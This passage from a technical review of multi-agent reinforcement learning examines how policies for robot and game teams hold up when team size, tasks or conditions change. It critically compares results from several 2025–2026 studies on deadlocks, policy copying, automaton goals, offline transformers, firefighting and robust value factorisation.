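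The simplest remedy is *padding*. The designer reserves inputs for, say, 17 teammates and fills the unused ones with zeros, so the network can run with teams of up to 18. But training changes a first-layer weight in proportion to its input, so the weights behind inputs that are always zero keep their random starting values. If a network trained with four robots is then run with five, the fifth robot's position passes through those random weights. Designers can avoid this by shuffling the teammates among the slots during training, but the network still never receives more than three filled slots at once while it trains.

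*Pooling* does away with slots. A small network φ turns the features xⱼ of each teammate into a vector, and the policy receives either the sum of these vectors or their mean:

sum = Σ φ(xⱼ), mean = Σ φ(xⱼ) / (N − 1), over the N − 1 teammates.

Both have the same length for every N, and the order of the teammates doesn't matter. But if the team grows from 4 to 18 agents, each agent has 17 teammates instead of 3. The sum can then grow by a factor of 17/3, or about 5.7, if the teammates all contribute similar vectors. (If their contributions are independent and average zero, the typical growth is the square root of that, about 2.4.) The later layers learned from smaller values, and their training doesn't determine how they respond to larger ones.

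Averaging φ over teammates keeps the result in the range seen during training but loses the number of teammates. If φ returns 1 for a robot in the left aisle and 0 otherwise, the mean is 1 whether all three teammates or all seventeen are there, although the aisle may have room for three robots and not for seventeen. Adding team size as an input doesn't help if all training used four robots, because the input was constant and the network could not learn how to use it. It helps only when training includes several team sizes, as in curricula that enlarge the team.

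*Attention* replaces the plain mean with a weighted one. The agent computes a query vector q from its own situation and a key vector kⱼ for each teammate, and teammate j gets the weight

exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d),

where d is the length of the keys. A robot on a collision course can therefore count for more than one at the far end of the floor. The weights still add up to 1, so a larger crowd takes weight away from the robot that matters. The last column of the table assumes that one relevant teammate has a score q·kⱼ/√d of 3 and all the others have 0.

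| Team size | Teammates | Largest growth of a sum, compared with a team of 4 | Weight of one teammate in a mean | Weight of the relevant teammate under attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1.0 | 33% | 91% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.3 | 25% | 87% |
| 8 | 7 | 2.3 | 14% | 77% |
| 18 | 17 | 5.7 | 6% | 56% |

Two methods from 2021, UPDeT and REFIL, made attention over *entities* (teammates, enemies and objects) popular in this field. UPDeT derives each attack action in StarCraft from the enemy it targets, so the number of actions grows with the number of enemies. REFIL splits the entities into random groups during training and estimates the team's value from the interactions within and between the groups. This gives the agents some practice with smaller teams inside a larger one.

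In *MDGAM-Based Cooperative Task Scheduling for Communication-Constrained Distributed Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Huang and Shen, 2026), each agent builds a graph of itself, its depot, the candidate tasks and the agents it can currently reach. An attention network scores every task and turns the scores into probabilities, assigning zero to tasks the agent cannot do. The same parameters therefore work for any number of agents and tasks.

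A further option is a *hypernetwork*, a network whose output is the parameters of another network. Büchi, Flageat and colleagues (2026), in *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give all agents one shared policy and let a hypernetwork add an individual correction to its last layer. Before a final function that keeps actions within their limits, the output for behaviour m is

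W φ(o) + α Dₘ Cₘ φ(o).

Here φ(o) denotes the features the shared network extracts from the agent's observation, and W is the shared last layer. The hypernetwork generates the small matrices Dₘ and Cₘ, and α scales the corrections so that the behaviours differ by a chosen amount on average. The hypernetwork uses attention over the agents, so it can produce corrections for a team of any size. It runs at the start of an episode and again whenever a predefined event occurs, such as when an agent is lost or a door opens.

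### Robots that have to untangle themselves

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) contains the clearest test over a wide range of team sizes. A *deadlock* occurs when robots block each other and none can move on, for example when two meet head-on in a single-lane aisle. Each simulated robot has its own goal on a grid. An episode succeeds only if all robots are on their goals at the same moment within 100 steps, so a robot that arrives early may have to leave its goal to let another pass.

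A limited view keeps the input the same size when robots are added, as it does in RWARE. In Müller's experiment, each robot observes its own position, its goal and the 5×5 cells around it. Each cell holds a code for free space, a wall, another robot, the robot's own goal or another robot's goal. Müller trained a shared policy with four robots, random starts and random goals, using PPO and, separately, IMPALA, an algorithm that gathers experience with many parallel workers. He then tested larger teams without changing the policy's parameters.

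For comparison, he ran two classical planners. *Conflict-based search* (CBS) computes routes for the whole team and removes the conflicts between them before any robot moves. A multi-agent version of the A* search algorithm (MA-A*) lets robots set off immediately and adjust their routes when they meet. The table covers a warehouse with parallel aisles and a production hall with dead ends.

| Method | Warehouse, 4 robots | Warehouse, larger teams | Production hall, 4 robots | Production hall, larger teams |
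|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 96% | high up to 8, then a gradual decline; fails beyond 17 | 97% | high up to 8, steep decline beyond 10; fails at 18 |
| IMPALA | 90% | slightly below PPO; fails at 16 | 93% | similar to PPO; fails at 17 |
| CBS | 83% | moderate up to 9; fails beyond 13 | 77% | fails at 13 |
| MA-A* | 100% | below 50% at 6; fails beyond 8 | 34% | fails at 8 |

An episode fails if even one robot is blocked, so PPO's success with twice as many robots as in training is good evidence of coordination. This rule also makes larger teams look worse, but it can't explain the failure with eighteen robots. If each robot reached its goal independently, a success rate of 97% with four robots would imply 0.97^(18/4), or about 87%, with eighteen. The actual rate was zero, so the robots must have been getting in each other's way.

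Müller attributes the decline to the combinatorial growth of the state and action space. This explanation fits a central planner better than it fits these robots, because each robot still chooses among five moves based on 25 cells. Crowding seems a more likely cause. The floor stayed the same size, so going from 4 to 18 robots multiplied the number of robots per free cell by 4.5 and raised the number of pairs that can block each other from 6 to 153. Each robot still had only one trip to make, but the limit was still 100 steps, and some of the crowded episodes may have had no solution within it.

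Unfamiliar observations are another possible cause. During training, no robot had more than three others in view. With eighteen robots on the floor, the expected number in view is about 5.7 times as high, so the network has to respond to patterns that did not occur in training, even though the fixed window keeps the input length the same.

The classical planners were not trained for any team size, and they failed sooner. This suggests that the task itself became much harder, although CBS may have failed partly because the planners had only one minute to compute. An experiment by Müller also suggests that larger teams make the task harder. He trained one to four vehicles on a fixed network of single-lane tracks in an industrial simulator, with separate training for each team size. Between two and four vehicles, the mean reward fell by 18% and its standard deviation doubled. No policy faced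 a new team size, so the cause was probably congestion, perhaps together with training settings that he had tuned for two vehicles.

Separating the causes would take two more tests. If a team trained with eighteen robots on the same floor also failed, the old policy would not be the cause. If the old policy worked for eighteen robots on a floor 4.5 times as large, density would be the main problem. The second test would not fully isolate density, because each robot's input includes its coordinates, and a larger floor has coordinates that did not occur in training.

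### One policy for the whole team

Comparisons with newly trained teams are available for smaller changes in team size. Takahagi, Motokawa and Sugawara (2026), in *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes*, study agents that collect objects on a grid of 49×25 cells in episodes of 200 steps. The grid always holds 80 objects, because a new one appears whenever an agent collects one. Collecting an object adds 1 point and a collision subtracts 1.

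A manager gives each agent a map of its assigned area, which is either the whole floor or one half of it. The agent gets no reward for objects outside this area. It also receives the sum of its teammates' maps, which shows how many teammates are assigned to each cell. An earlier version of the method used a separate input layer for each agent's position. The new version combines these layers into one, and with four agents it learned about as well as the earlier version.

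The four agents trained for 30,000 episodes and learned four different policies. Takahagi and colleagues then copied one of these policies to every member of a new team, with no further training. They compared these teams with teams trained from scratch at the target size, for 10,000 episodes with three agents, 30,000 with four and 50,000 with five. The results for copied teams are averages over the four source policies.

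| Team size | From scratch: reward / objects | Copied: reward / objects | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 103.1 / 117.8 | 116.1 / 117.6 | +12.6% |
| 4 | 141.5 / 143.8 | 131.5 / 134.1 | −7.1% |
| 5 | 145.6 / 150.0 | 140.3 / 145.8 | −3.6% |

The team size doesn't change in the four-agent row, so the 7% drop in performance comes from copying alone. This is probably because the separately trained agents had divided the work among themselves. Maps of where the agents collected objects show that the original agents specialise in different parts of their assigned half, while the copies spread evenly over it.

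The other two rows are harder to interpret because the training lengths differ. At three agents, the copied policy had three times as much training as the team it beat. Both teams collected almost the same number of objects, and Takahagi and colleagues attribute the copied policy's higher reward to better coordination, such as avoiding collisions. The advantage probably comes from the longer training rather than from copying. At five agents, the copied policy had less training than its rival and lost only 3.6%, but this result is hard to judge without knowing how good the rival was.

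A second experiment helps to answer this. In *warm-start retraining*, the new team begins with copies of the old policy and continues to learn. The researchers chose the source policy with the best average score for this, and the results were much better than those of either earlier approach:

| Team size | Further episodes | Reward | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 | 125.9 | 127.1 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 133.3 | 133.8 |
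| 5 | 5,000 | 149.1 | 153.4 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 161.4 | 163.2 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 150.0 | 159.5 |

The teams that trained from scratch were therefore far from the best achievable level. The copied policy falls about 13% short of the best retrained teams in reward at both three and five agents. Copying the policy and changing the team size both contribute to this shortfall, and separating their effects would require a retrained team of four. Some of the shortfall also comes from comparing an average source policy with the best one.

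Takahagi and colleagues report that a warm start reduced training by up to 90%, since five agents needed 5,000 episodes to overtake a team trained from scratch for 50,000. This figure excludes the 30,000 episodes used to train the source policy. With those included, the reduction for five agents is 30%, and the team of three needed 33,000 episodes instead of 10,000. An operator who already has a trained team can ignore the earlier training. But retraining began with fully random actions, and rewards were negative at first, so it would have to take place in a simulator while the real robots kept their old policies. The five-agent team's reward also fell by 7% between 20,000 and 50,000 episodes, possibly because of overfitting.

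In the copied teams, the number of objects per agent falls by 13%, from 33.5 with four agents to 29.2 with five. It falls by 17% in the teams trained from scratch, so the decline has little to do with copying. Five agents share the same 80 objects and the same floor as four, which leaves 16 objects per agent instead of 20, and less space. An operator who looked only at output per robot might wrongly blame the policy for the decline.

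The evidence for six and eight agents consists of maps of where each agent collected objects, without scores. In the team of eight, six agents had instructions to work in the lower half and two could work anywhere. These two mostly went to the upper half, as they should. For each of them, the summed map had a value of 7 in the lower half, whereas the maximum possible in a team of four is 3. The policy evidently handled a sum outside its training range, at least in this case. It is unknown whether the eight agents collided more often or collected fewer objects than a team trained for the purpose.

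The researchers did not train teams of six and eight for comparison because of the computation required. With five possible maps, eight agents can receive 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations of instructions, and by their calculation it would take about 6.8 million episodes to have a 99% chance of encountering all of them. But training doesn't need to cover every combination, because the policy receives only the sum of the other agents' maps, which doesn't depend on which teammate has which map. Five maps can be distributed among seven teammates in 330 ways if order doesn't matter, so each agent can face at most 5 × 330 = 1,650 different situations. Training a proper baseline for eight agents might therefore be feasible.

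### When extra agents bring extra information

In the scheduling problem of Wang and colleagues, each task has a place, a type, a time window and a duration. An agent must have the right capability, arrive in time and return to its depot before a deadline. Agents don't physically block each other, but if two choose the same task, the later one makes the trip for nothing. Agents can exchange messages directly only within a certain radius, though a chain of agents can pass them further. The team's reward is the number of tasks it completes.

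Adding agents changes this problem in several ways at once. There are fewer tasks per agent, so more agents compete for each one. Communication also improves, because if the area and communication radius stay the same, the average number of agents within direct range grows in proportion to N − 1, and groups that were cut off from each other may become connected. A larger team can therefore perform better because its agents are better informed, even if the policy is no better at coordinating them.

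The number of completed tasks can't be compared directly across team sizes. Suppose four agents complete 30 out of 40 tasks and six agents complete 38. The increase doesn't show that the policy suits a team of six, since a policy trained with six might complete all 40. A fair test compares the two policies on the same tasks with six agents. The size of the change also matters. Going from ten agents to twelve gives each agent 11 others instead of 9, so a sum over them grows by at most 22%, and a mean or an attention weight hardly changes. A policy that works with twelve agents may therefore still fail with twenty.

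Wang and colleagues report that in medium-sized problems with an intermediate radius, their method completes 4.13% more tasks than PI-maxAss, a hand-designed method for distributed scheduling, and 3.74% more than CAM, an earlier learned method. These figures don't measure transfer to a new team size. Resuming training after the team changes should be easier with this method because there is no critic to rebuild. The algorithm instead compares each run with other runs on equivalent versions of the same problem, for example with all locations rotated.

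### New policies after an event

Büchi and colleagues make the broadest claim of the four studies. They report that their event-triggered hypernetwork keeps its performance on four simulated tasks at every team size they tried, both inside and outside the training range, while the other methods stagnate or lose performance. At the original team sizes, the hypernetwork completes at least 95% of episodes on every task. The results come from five training runs per method.

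The comparison across team sizes is weaker than it sounds, because most of the competing methods have no procedure for adding an agent:

- *HyperMARL* generates a policy for each agent from its identity at the start of an episode. It can't accept a new team size, so the researchers left it out of this test.
- *DiCo* trains a separate correction network for every agent. The researchers copied existing policies to the additional agents.
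- With *parameter sharing*, they copied the existing policy as well.
- *CASH* has a hypernetwork that generates new parameters at every step, and it is the only competitor that creates policies for new agents.

Copying puts DiCo at a particular disadvantage. In the Dispersion task, all agents start in the centre and have to spread out over several targets. An agent and its copy have the same parameters and start with nearly the same observations, so they will tend to head for the same target. A poor result then shows that DiCo lacks a way to assign roles to added agents, but not that a team trained with DiCo at the new size would do badly. In the experiment by Takahagi and colleagues, copying lowered performance by 7% without any change in team size, which gives an idea of how large the effect could be.

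Some of the competing methods were also failing before the team size changed. On Football, where three agents play against a scripted team, every competing method has a completion rate near zero at the original size. Their scores could hardly fall further, so the gap between them and the new method at other sizes doesn't measure transfer. On Dispersion, CASH completes about 50% and DiCo about 80% at the original size. A fair comparison would measure each method against its own score at the original size, and the new method also against a version of itself trained at each target size.

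Performance may have stayed stable partly because the tests were easy. In Reverse Transport, the agents stand inside a package and push it to a goal. One agent can barely move the package alone, so each additional agent makes the job easier. The median completion rate is already 100%, so the number of steps to the goal would be a better measure of coordination. In Dispersion, if the number of targets doesn't grow with the team, each extra agent leaves less work for the others, and even a poorly coordinated team may reach every target.

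The researchers also removed one component at a time. When the hypernetwork ran only once, at the start, the median completion rate fell from 96% to 88% on Navigation, where agents search for targets with short-range sensors, and from 98% to 86% on Dispersion. Without diversity control, it fell to 84% on Navigation and 91% on Dispersion. These tests used the original team sizes, so they help explain why the method performs well but not why it might transfer to other sizes. An attention policy without generated parameters would have been a useful comparison, because it accepts any team size and needs no copying.

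Tests that remove agents in the middle of an episode are closer to what an operator faces when a robot breaks down. In Pressure Plate, one of three agents must stand on a plate to hold a door open while the others pass. One of them must then hold a second plate on the far side so the agent left behind can follow. Büchi and colleagues removed the first agent to reach the second plate. Another agent then had to take over its role, so success required coordination as well as a network that accepts a smaller team. In Football, they removed an agent at a random moment.

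They report that the team recovers in both cases and that its performance stays above that of the competing methods in the main comparison. On Football, those methods perform close to zero, so staying above them is easy. A comparison with a team of two that had trained as a team of two would be more demanding, and would show how much of any loss is unavoidable with one player fewer.

The method also relies on information that a warehouse might not have. The designer defines the events in advance, and the removal of an agent is one of them, so the system is informed of the loss immediately. In a real warehouse, a robot that stops responding may only have lost its radio link. The hypernetwork also needs the observations of all agents at each event, so execution is no longer decentralised. Büchi and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the hypernetwork a single point of failure. If its computer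 fails at the same time as a robot, the remaining robots keep their previous roles.

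## Experiments that change the task after training

A policy with fixed parameters responds only to its inputs. Robots trained to deliver to the north workstation will keep driving north when only deliveries to the south workstation count, unless their inputs reflect the change. The designer can add a description of the goal to each agent's input, or the agents can try to work out the task from what they observe. The designer can also train a single policy on records of many tasks and hope that it handles related ones.

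### Goals written as automata

Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make the goal an input. They write each agent's task as a *deterministic finite automaton*, which is a set of states with a rule for moving between them. The agents walk on a grid with numbered tokens, and the automaton reads the token under the agent at each step. The task "reach A, then B, and avoid C" needs four states:

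| State | Meaning | Next state on A | Next state on B | Next state on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | nothing reached yet | q₁ | q₀ | q₃ |
| q₁ | A reached | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ |
| q₂ | task complete | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ |
| q₃ | task failed | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ |

When the agent reaches A, the software moves the automaton to q₁ and deletes q₀, which can no longer occur. The remaining three-state automaton, for "reach B and avoid C", becomes the agent's task. An encoder network turns the automaton into a vector. At every step, each agent's policy receives the agent's index, the whole grid as viewed from the agent's position, and the vectors for all the agents' remaining tasks. It outputs one of five moves.

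The agent doesn't have to remember that it has been to A, because its input already reflects this. When Yalcinkaya and colleagues instead gave policies only the original automaton and a recurrent memory for tracking progress, success never rose above 50% in the two-agent layouts. Information about teammates' tasks also matters, because a door in these grids opens only while an agent stands on a button of the same colour. In one run, an agent without a task of its own held a door open so that its teammate could finish by reaching one token instead of two.

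The team earns a reward of 1 when all its automata are complete. Since this rarely happens early in training, each agent also gets γΦ′ − Φ at every step, where Φ and Φ′ are 1 if its own task is complete before and after the step, respectively, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, an agent gets 0.99 for finishing its task and loses 0.01 at each later step. Extra rewards of this form do not change which policies are optimal. Without them, none of the versions learned to coordinate well.

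Agents can also use their trained networks to divide up the tasks. Each agent has a value network that estimates its future reward under a given assignment. Before the episode starts, the agents add up their estimates for every possible assignment and pick the one with the highest total. In a two-agent layout where the agents start in different rooms, this raised success from 89.0% to 91.9% on tasks that require reaching tokens in a given order. It made almost no difference in layouts where the agents start in nearly equivalent positions. Inaccurate estimates can lead to a poor assignment, and the number of assignments to compare grows from 2 for two agents to about 3.6 million for ten.

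Training used random automata with at most 5 states. The tests used new automata, first with up to 5 states and then with up to 10. For tasks that only list tokens to reach in order, these limits allow up to four and up to nine tokens. The table shows success rates on such tasks with random assignment. A "learned" encoder was trained together with the policy, and a "pretrained" encoder was trained beforehand and then kept fixed.

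| Layout | Learned encoder, up to 5 states | Learned encoder, up to 10 states | Pretrained encoder, up to 10 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons, 2 agents | 92.0% | 77.8% | 67.7% |
| Rooms, 2 agents | 91.5% | 85.1% | 72.3% |
| Buttons, 4 agents | 72.5% | 34.5% | 48.2% |
| Rooms, 4 agents | 75.6% | 39.4% | 53.9% |

The two-agent results with a learned encoder are the best evidence that these policies can handle longer tasks than they trained on. The pretrained encoder had already processed automata with up to 10 states, so teams using it faced longer tasks that were new only to the policy. With four agents, the pretrained encoder did better than the learned one, but the comparison is slightly uneven because limited memory restricted the teams with a learned encoder to training on 32 parallel copies of the game instead of 64.

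The tests with up to 10 states also include smaller automata, so success on the larger ones alone is probably lower than the table suggests. Some of the failures may also occur because episodes have a time limit and nine tokens take longer to reach than four. Tasks with tokens to avoid were harder still. With the learned encoder, success on them in the two-agent Buttons layout fell from 76.2% to 36.8% when the maximum automaton size rose from 5 states to 10.

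Agents were trained separately on each layout, so the lower scores with four agents do not measure transfer to a larger team. The goal changed after training, and the reward changed with it, so stepping on C could complete one task and ruin another. The grid stayed the same, and each new task was a new combination of reaching or avoiding known tokens. A warehouse team trained in this way might cope with "south before north", but it couldn't scan a shelf if no training task had involved scanning. The method also requires every agent to observe the full state and the software to reliably detect when part of a task is complete.

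### Working out the task from observations

*ADAPT* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) gives agents no description of the task. Each agent trains its own network on its own observations, without a central critic. A recurrent unit keeps a memory vector for each object the agent observes, and attention combines these vectors into a *context*. The agent scores its own movements using the average of the context over all objects. It scores an attack on a particular enemy using the part of the context that belongs to that enemy, as in UPDeT.

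A *dynamic-consistency loss* is meant to keep the context in step with the environment. Let ΔO be the normalised size of the change in the agent's observations from one step to the next, and let ΔH and ΔA be the corresponding changes in the memory and the context. The loss is

ξ · [mean of h(ΔO − ΔH) + mean of h(ΔO − ΔA)],

where ξ sets its weight and h is the *Huber function*, equal to x²/2 for differences up to 1 and |x| − 1/2 for larger ones. If the observations change by 1.5, the memory by 0.5 and the context by 0, the loss for that step is ξ(0.5 + 1.0) = 1.5ξ.

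The loss compares only how much the context and the observations change, so a context that changes a lot when the observations do can satisfy it without containing any information about the goal. The reward is also not an input at execution. If urgent orders start to count double but carry no visible mark, a robot cannot infer the change. The experiments compare the complete method with other methods, so they don't show how much the loss contributes.

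Since every agent has its own network, it is unclear which network each member of a new team should use. Zhang and colleagues let all the networks evaluate an agent's observation at every step. The agent then takes the action proposed by the network with the highest *FINE* (Foresight Index for Multi-Agent):

FINE = (highest action value now) / (highest action value at the start of the episode).

The division is supposed to correct for networks that overestimate everything. If one network's value has gone from 20 to 12 and another's from 10 to 8, their indices are 0.6 and 0.8, so the agent follows the second network even though its current value is lower.

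The mathematical justification for FINE is weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues assume that a network's initial value Q₀ equals the discounted rewards collected so far, G, plus γᵗ times its current value. This gives FINE = (1 − G/Q₀)/γᵗ. They interpret a high index as foresight because most of the return is still to come. But all the networks evaluate the same agent, so G is the same for each. If the assumption held for every network, the one with the highest initial estimate would have the highest index, and selecting it would reinforce the overestimation that FINE is meant to correct. For example, with G = 5 and γ close to 1, initial estimates of 10 and 20 give indices of about 0.5 and 0.75.

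The evidence for FINE therefore comes from experiments. The table shows win rates in StarCraft battles between equal teams of marines. "Voting" means the agent takes the action most networks propose. OPT is another attention-based method, used here with centralised training.

| Training → test | ADAPT with FINE | ADAPT with voting | UPDeT | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 → 5 against 5 | 47% | 43% | 39% | 15% |
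| 5 against 5 → 7 against 7 | 86% | 73% | 63% | 80% |

ADAPT teams that trained directly on five-against-five battles won 98% of them, so the transferred policy won about half as often. The UPDeT scores come from its original paper, not from a new run under the same conditions.

In a second game, predators have to catch every prey at least once. Teams trained with three predators and three prey won 79% of games with twenty of each, and 74% with ten predators and twelve prey. FINE did better than voting in 9 of 12 new line-ups. After training with four predators and two prey, however, OPT won 83% of games with twenty of each, compared with 67% for ADAPT with FINE. The prey move at random within the arena, so a large group of predators will catch some of them by luck. The comparison doesn't include a test with randomly moving predators, which would show how many.

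In both games, only the number of units changed, while the reward rule and the required skills stayed the same. The results are therefore better evidence about team size than about new goals, although Zhang and colleagues write about inferring "task-level contexts". Their other term, "structural generalization", describes the tests more accurately. Testing inference would require keeping the units the same and changing the team's goal, for example by rewarding predators for guarding the prey.

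### One policy from the logs of many tasks

In *offline* reinforcement learning, a network learns from stored records without trying actions itself. In *STAIRS-Former*, Jeon, Cho and Sung (2026) trained a transformer, a network built from attention layers, on recorded StarCraft battles played by QMIX teams at different levels of skill. For each set of tasks, they pooled up to 2,000 battles from each of three line-ups. The network learned both to predict returns and to imitate the recorded actions.

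Each unit enters the network as a separate vector. Two more vectors serve as memory, one updated at every step and the other at every third step. During training, the researchers randomly removed 10% of the vectors for other units to expose the network to different numbers of units.

On average, the policies won 77.9% of battles with line-ups from training and 64.0% with new ones. HiSSD, the best earlier method in the comparison, won 64.8% and 54.7%. These averages cover three sets of tasks and four kinds of records, and results differed greatly between battles. The table shows some of the results for marines, using records from the most skilled teams.

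| Marines against enemy marines | In training? | STAIRS-Former | HiSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against 6 | yes | 70.6% | 72.5% |
| 9 against 10 | yes | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 12 against 12 | no | 99.4% | 78.8% |
| 10 against 11 | no | 87.5% | 80.6% |
| 8 against 9 | no | 35.6% | 49.4% |
| 7 against 8 | no | 25.0% | 43.1% |
| 10 against 12 | no | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| 13 against 15 | no | 0.6% | 2.5% |

The result for seven against eight is the most surprising. The policy won only a quarter of these battles, even though both the team size and the numerical disadvantage lie between those of five against six and nine against ten, which it had learned. Interpolating between familiar team sizes is evidently not safe either. Ten marines against twelve is the same ratio as five against six, but the win rate was 6%, compared with 71% for five against six. The study doesn't include policies trained specifically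 for the new line-ups, so it's unclear how much of the drop in win rate is due to harder battles.

The quality of the records affected the win rate at least as much as whether a line-up was new. For mixed armies of two unit types, the average win rate over familiar and new line-ups was 75.0% with records from skilled teams and 24.3% with records from the training of a weaker team. With the weaker team's records, the policy won only 21% to 29% of its battles even on the three familiar line-ups. An operator with logs from several warehouses would face the same problem if the logs came from badly coordinated robots.

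Randomly removing units seems to help learning in general rather than transfer in particular. Without it, the win rate fell by 2.2 percentage points on new line-ups and 1.9 points on familiar ones. In SMACv2, a version of the benchmark that randomises unit types and starting positions, the policies won only 31.0% of battles at familiar team sizes and 30.0% at new ones. The drop may be small because training on varied armies made the exact number of units less important.

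Jeon and colleagues call the work multi-task learning, and they state that the tasks within each StarCraft set differ only in the numbers of units. The reward rule stays the same, and skills such as concentrating fire on one enemy remain useful throughout. Battles against larger armies may demand better tactics, and the policies mostly failed in those battles. An "unseen task" in these results is therefore a new line-up of units. The scores are not evidence that a policy trained to win battles could perform a different kind of task, such as escorting a unit across the map.

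### Tasks that appear and vanish

In a working warehouse, orders arrive and disappear all day. Padding a network's input to handle them requires fixing a maximum number of orders in advance. *PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit with a *pointer network*, which chooses directly from the current list of tasks.

The network first computes the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of each feature over the current agents and turns them into a vector q. It also computes a vector kₓ for each available task x, plus one for doing nothing. Each option gets the score

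uₓ = vᵀ tanh(W₁kₓ + W₂q),

where v, W₁ and W₂ are learned parameters. The scores turn into probabilities by the same formula as attention weights.

If fire A has a score of 2, fire B has 1 and doing nothing has 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If a third fire appears with a score of 2, the probabilities become 40% each for A and the new fire, 15% for B and 5% for doing nothing. If A goes out instead, B gets 73%. The network needs no new parameters in either case.

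This simple design scores each fire using its own features and the team, but not the other fires, so a new fire C can't change the odds of choosing A over B. If C is next to A, switching to A might make sense, but the network can't take this into account unless A's input features reflect C's presence. Like a plain mean, the four statistics also leave out team size.

The test environment is a grid with firefighters at fixed positions. At each of 100 steps, an agent fights a fire within range or does nothing. Putting out a fire of size s earns 2ˢ points, and letting it burn out loses 2ˢ points. Agents that run out of suppressant leave to refill. In the table, "new fires" means that fires ignite at random. "New and spreading fires" means that they also spread to neighbouring cells and that refilling is less reliable. The comparison includes three learned methods and fixed rules that need no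 training.

| Method | 3×3 grid, new fires | 3×3 grid, new and spreading fires | 4×4 grid, new fires | 4×4 grid, new and spreading fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLATO | 112.8 | 80.5 | 228.8 | 149.4 |
| DICG (learned coordination graph) | 59.8 | 40.8 | 128.6 | 74.4 |
| DGN (graph network over agents) | 44.6 | 31.6 | 83.0 | 64.2 |
| MOHITO (built for changing tasks) | 42.4 | 47.2 | 42.0 | 33.9 |
| Weakest fire first | 70.4 | 37.4 | 137.4 | 49.4 |
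| Strongest fire first | 24.2 | 13.9 | 161.2 | 80.6 |
| Random choice | 11.5 | 0.9 | 49.8 | 35.5 |

PLATO scored clearly higher than every other method in all four comparisons. The other learned methods are weak baselines, however, since a fixed rule beat them all in three of the four columns. PLATO's advantage over the best fixed rule in each column is still large, at 42% to 115%. A fourth rule, never fighting any fire, scored between −12 and −18. In a closed setting with no new fires, no spreading and unlimited suppressant, PLATO, DICG, MOHITO and both fire-size rules scored the same.

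The score rewards extinguishing fires, so it doesn't measure how well the team limits damage. On the 4×4 grid, extinguishing every fire in the closed setting earned 12 points. When fires could spread, PLATO averaged 19.5, so some of its points came from additional fires. A policy could therefore score higher by letting a fire spread and then putting out both fires.

These tests involve changes during an episode, but PLATO had trained under the same kind of changes. The new fires also needed the same skill as the old ones, and the reward rule stayed the same. Saleh Abadi and colleagues changed the task after training by running the policies on grids of other sizes, with fires and agents in new positions. The results were mixed. After training on a 2×3 grid, PLATO led on a 3×3 grid with new fires, scoring 80.8 to DICG's 60.6. With new and spreading fires, it scored 5.0, compared with 25.3 for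 DICG and 27.2 for DGN. After training on a 3×3 grid, it beat DICG on a 5×5 grid in both conditions but lost to it on a 4×4 grid with new fires, by 49.2 to 61.9.

A version of PLATO with a recurrent memory transferred better in the hardest condition. After training on the 2×3 grid, it scored 18.5 on the 3×3 grid and 38.0 on the 4×4 grid, compared with 5.0 and 13.7 for the version without the memory. DICG still scored higher on both grids. The two versions of PLATO did not differ significantly when the researchers trained and tested them on the same grid, either 3×3 or 4×4.

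## Experiments that change the dynamics, the sensors or the opponents

A team of warehouse robots can face new conditions, such as a slippery floor or a dirty camera, even when its size and orders stay the same. To measure the effect, researchers usually train a team once, freeze its parameters and test it repeatedly while increasing one disturbance in steps, for example wheel slip of 0%, 5%, 10% and 20%. If J(δ) is the return under a disturbance of size δ, the relative loss is 1 − J(δ)/J(0).

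Relative loss alone can be misleading. A team whose score falls from 10 to 6 loses 40%, while a team whose score falls from 5 to 4 loses 20%, but the first team still scores higher. A slippery floor also slows any robot, so a fair comparison includes a team trained on that floor.

### Two ways to prepare a team

One countermeasure is to train on varied conditions. Each episode uses a level of wheel slip or a floor plan drawn from a list, and training maximises the policy's average return over the list. This requires a simulator that can produce those conditions.

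The other is to train against a worst case of bounded size, using the robust objective and uncertainty sets above. This leaves the simulator unchanged and alters only the learning target, so that the agents value each action as if the environment might behave worse than it does, within the radius of the set.

Robust value factorisation, the method of Qu and colleagues, adds this pessimism to QMIX and two related algorithms. With QMIX, one update goes as follows:

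1. The agents act in the ordinary simulator, usually choosing the action they value most and sometimes a random one. The software stores what happened.
2. The software draws a batch of stored steps. For each step, an older copy of every agent's network picks the best next action from that agent's own history.
3. An older copy of the mixing network combines the values of these actions into Q′, an estimate of what the team can still earn.
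4. Ordinary QMIX would now use r + γQ′ as its target, where r is the reward just received. The robust version replaces Q′ with something lower.
5. The current networks move towards the target, and from time to time the software copies them over the older ones.

How much lower the value in step 4 is depends on the uncertainty set. For the set that allows any outcome with probability ρ, the target is the ordinary one with the lower discount factor from the theory above:

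r + γ(1 − ρ)Q′.

If the set contains all transition models within a total variation distance of ρ, the target is

r + γ[(1 − ρ)η − max(η − Q′, 0)].

A separate network outputs η. It trains on its own batch to minimise the average of max(η − Q′, 0) − (1 − ρ)η, which is lowest when Q′ exceeds η with probability ρ. For ρ = 0.1, that η is the 90th percentile of the possible next values.

Suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.5, 6 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.2. The ordinary average is 7.2. With ρ = 0.1, the first robust rule gives 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48. The second, with η = 10, gives 9 − 2.8 = 6.2, because it moves 0.1 of the total probability from the best outcome to a failure state worth zero, which the method assumes exists.

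If an action always leads to the same next state, η equals Q′ and both rules give r + γ(1 − ρ)Q′. So in a deterministic simulator, the total variation version also amounts to training with a lower discount factor. Nothing changes at execution.

### A game built around one risk

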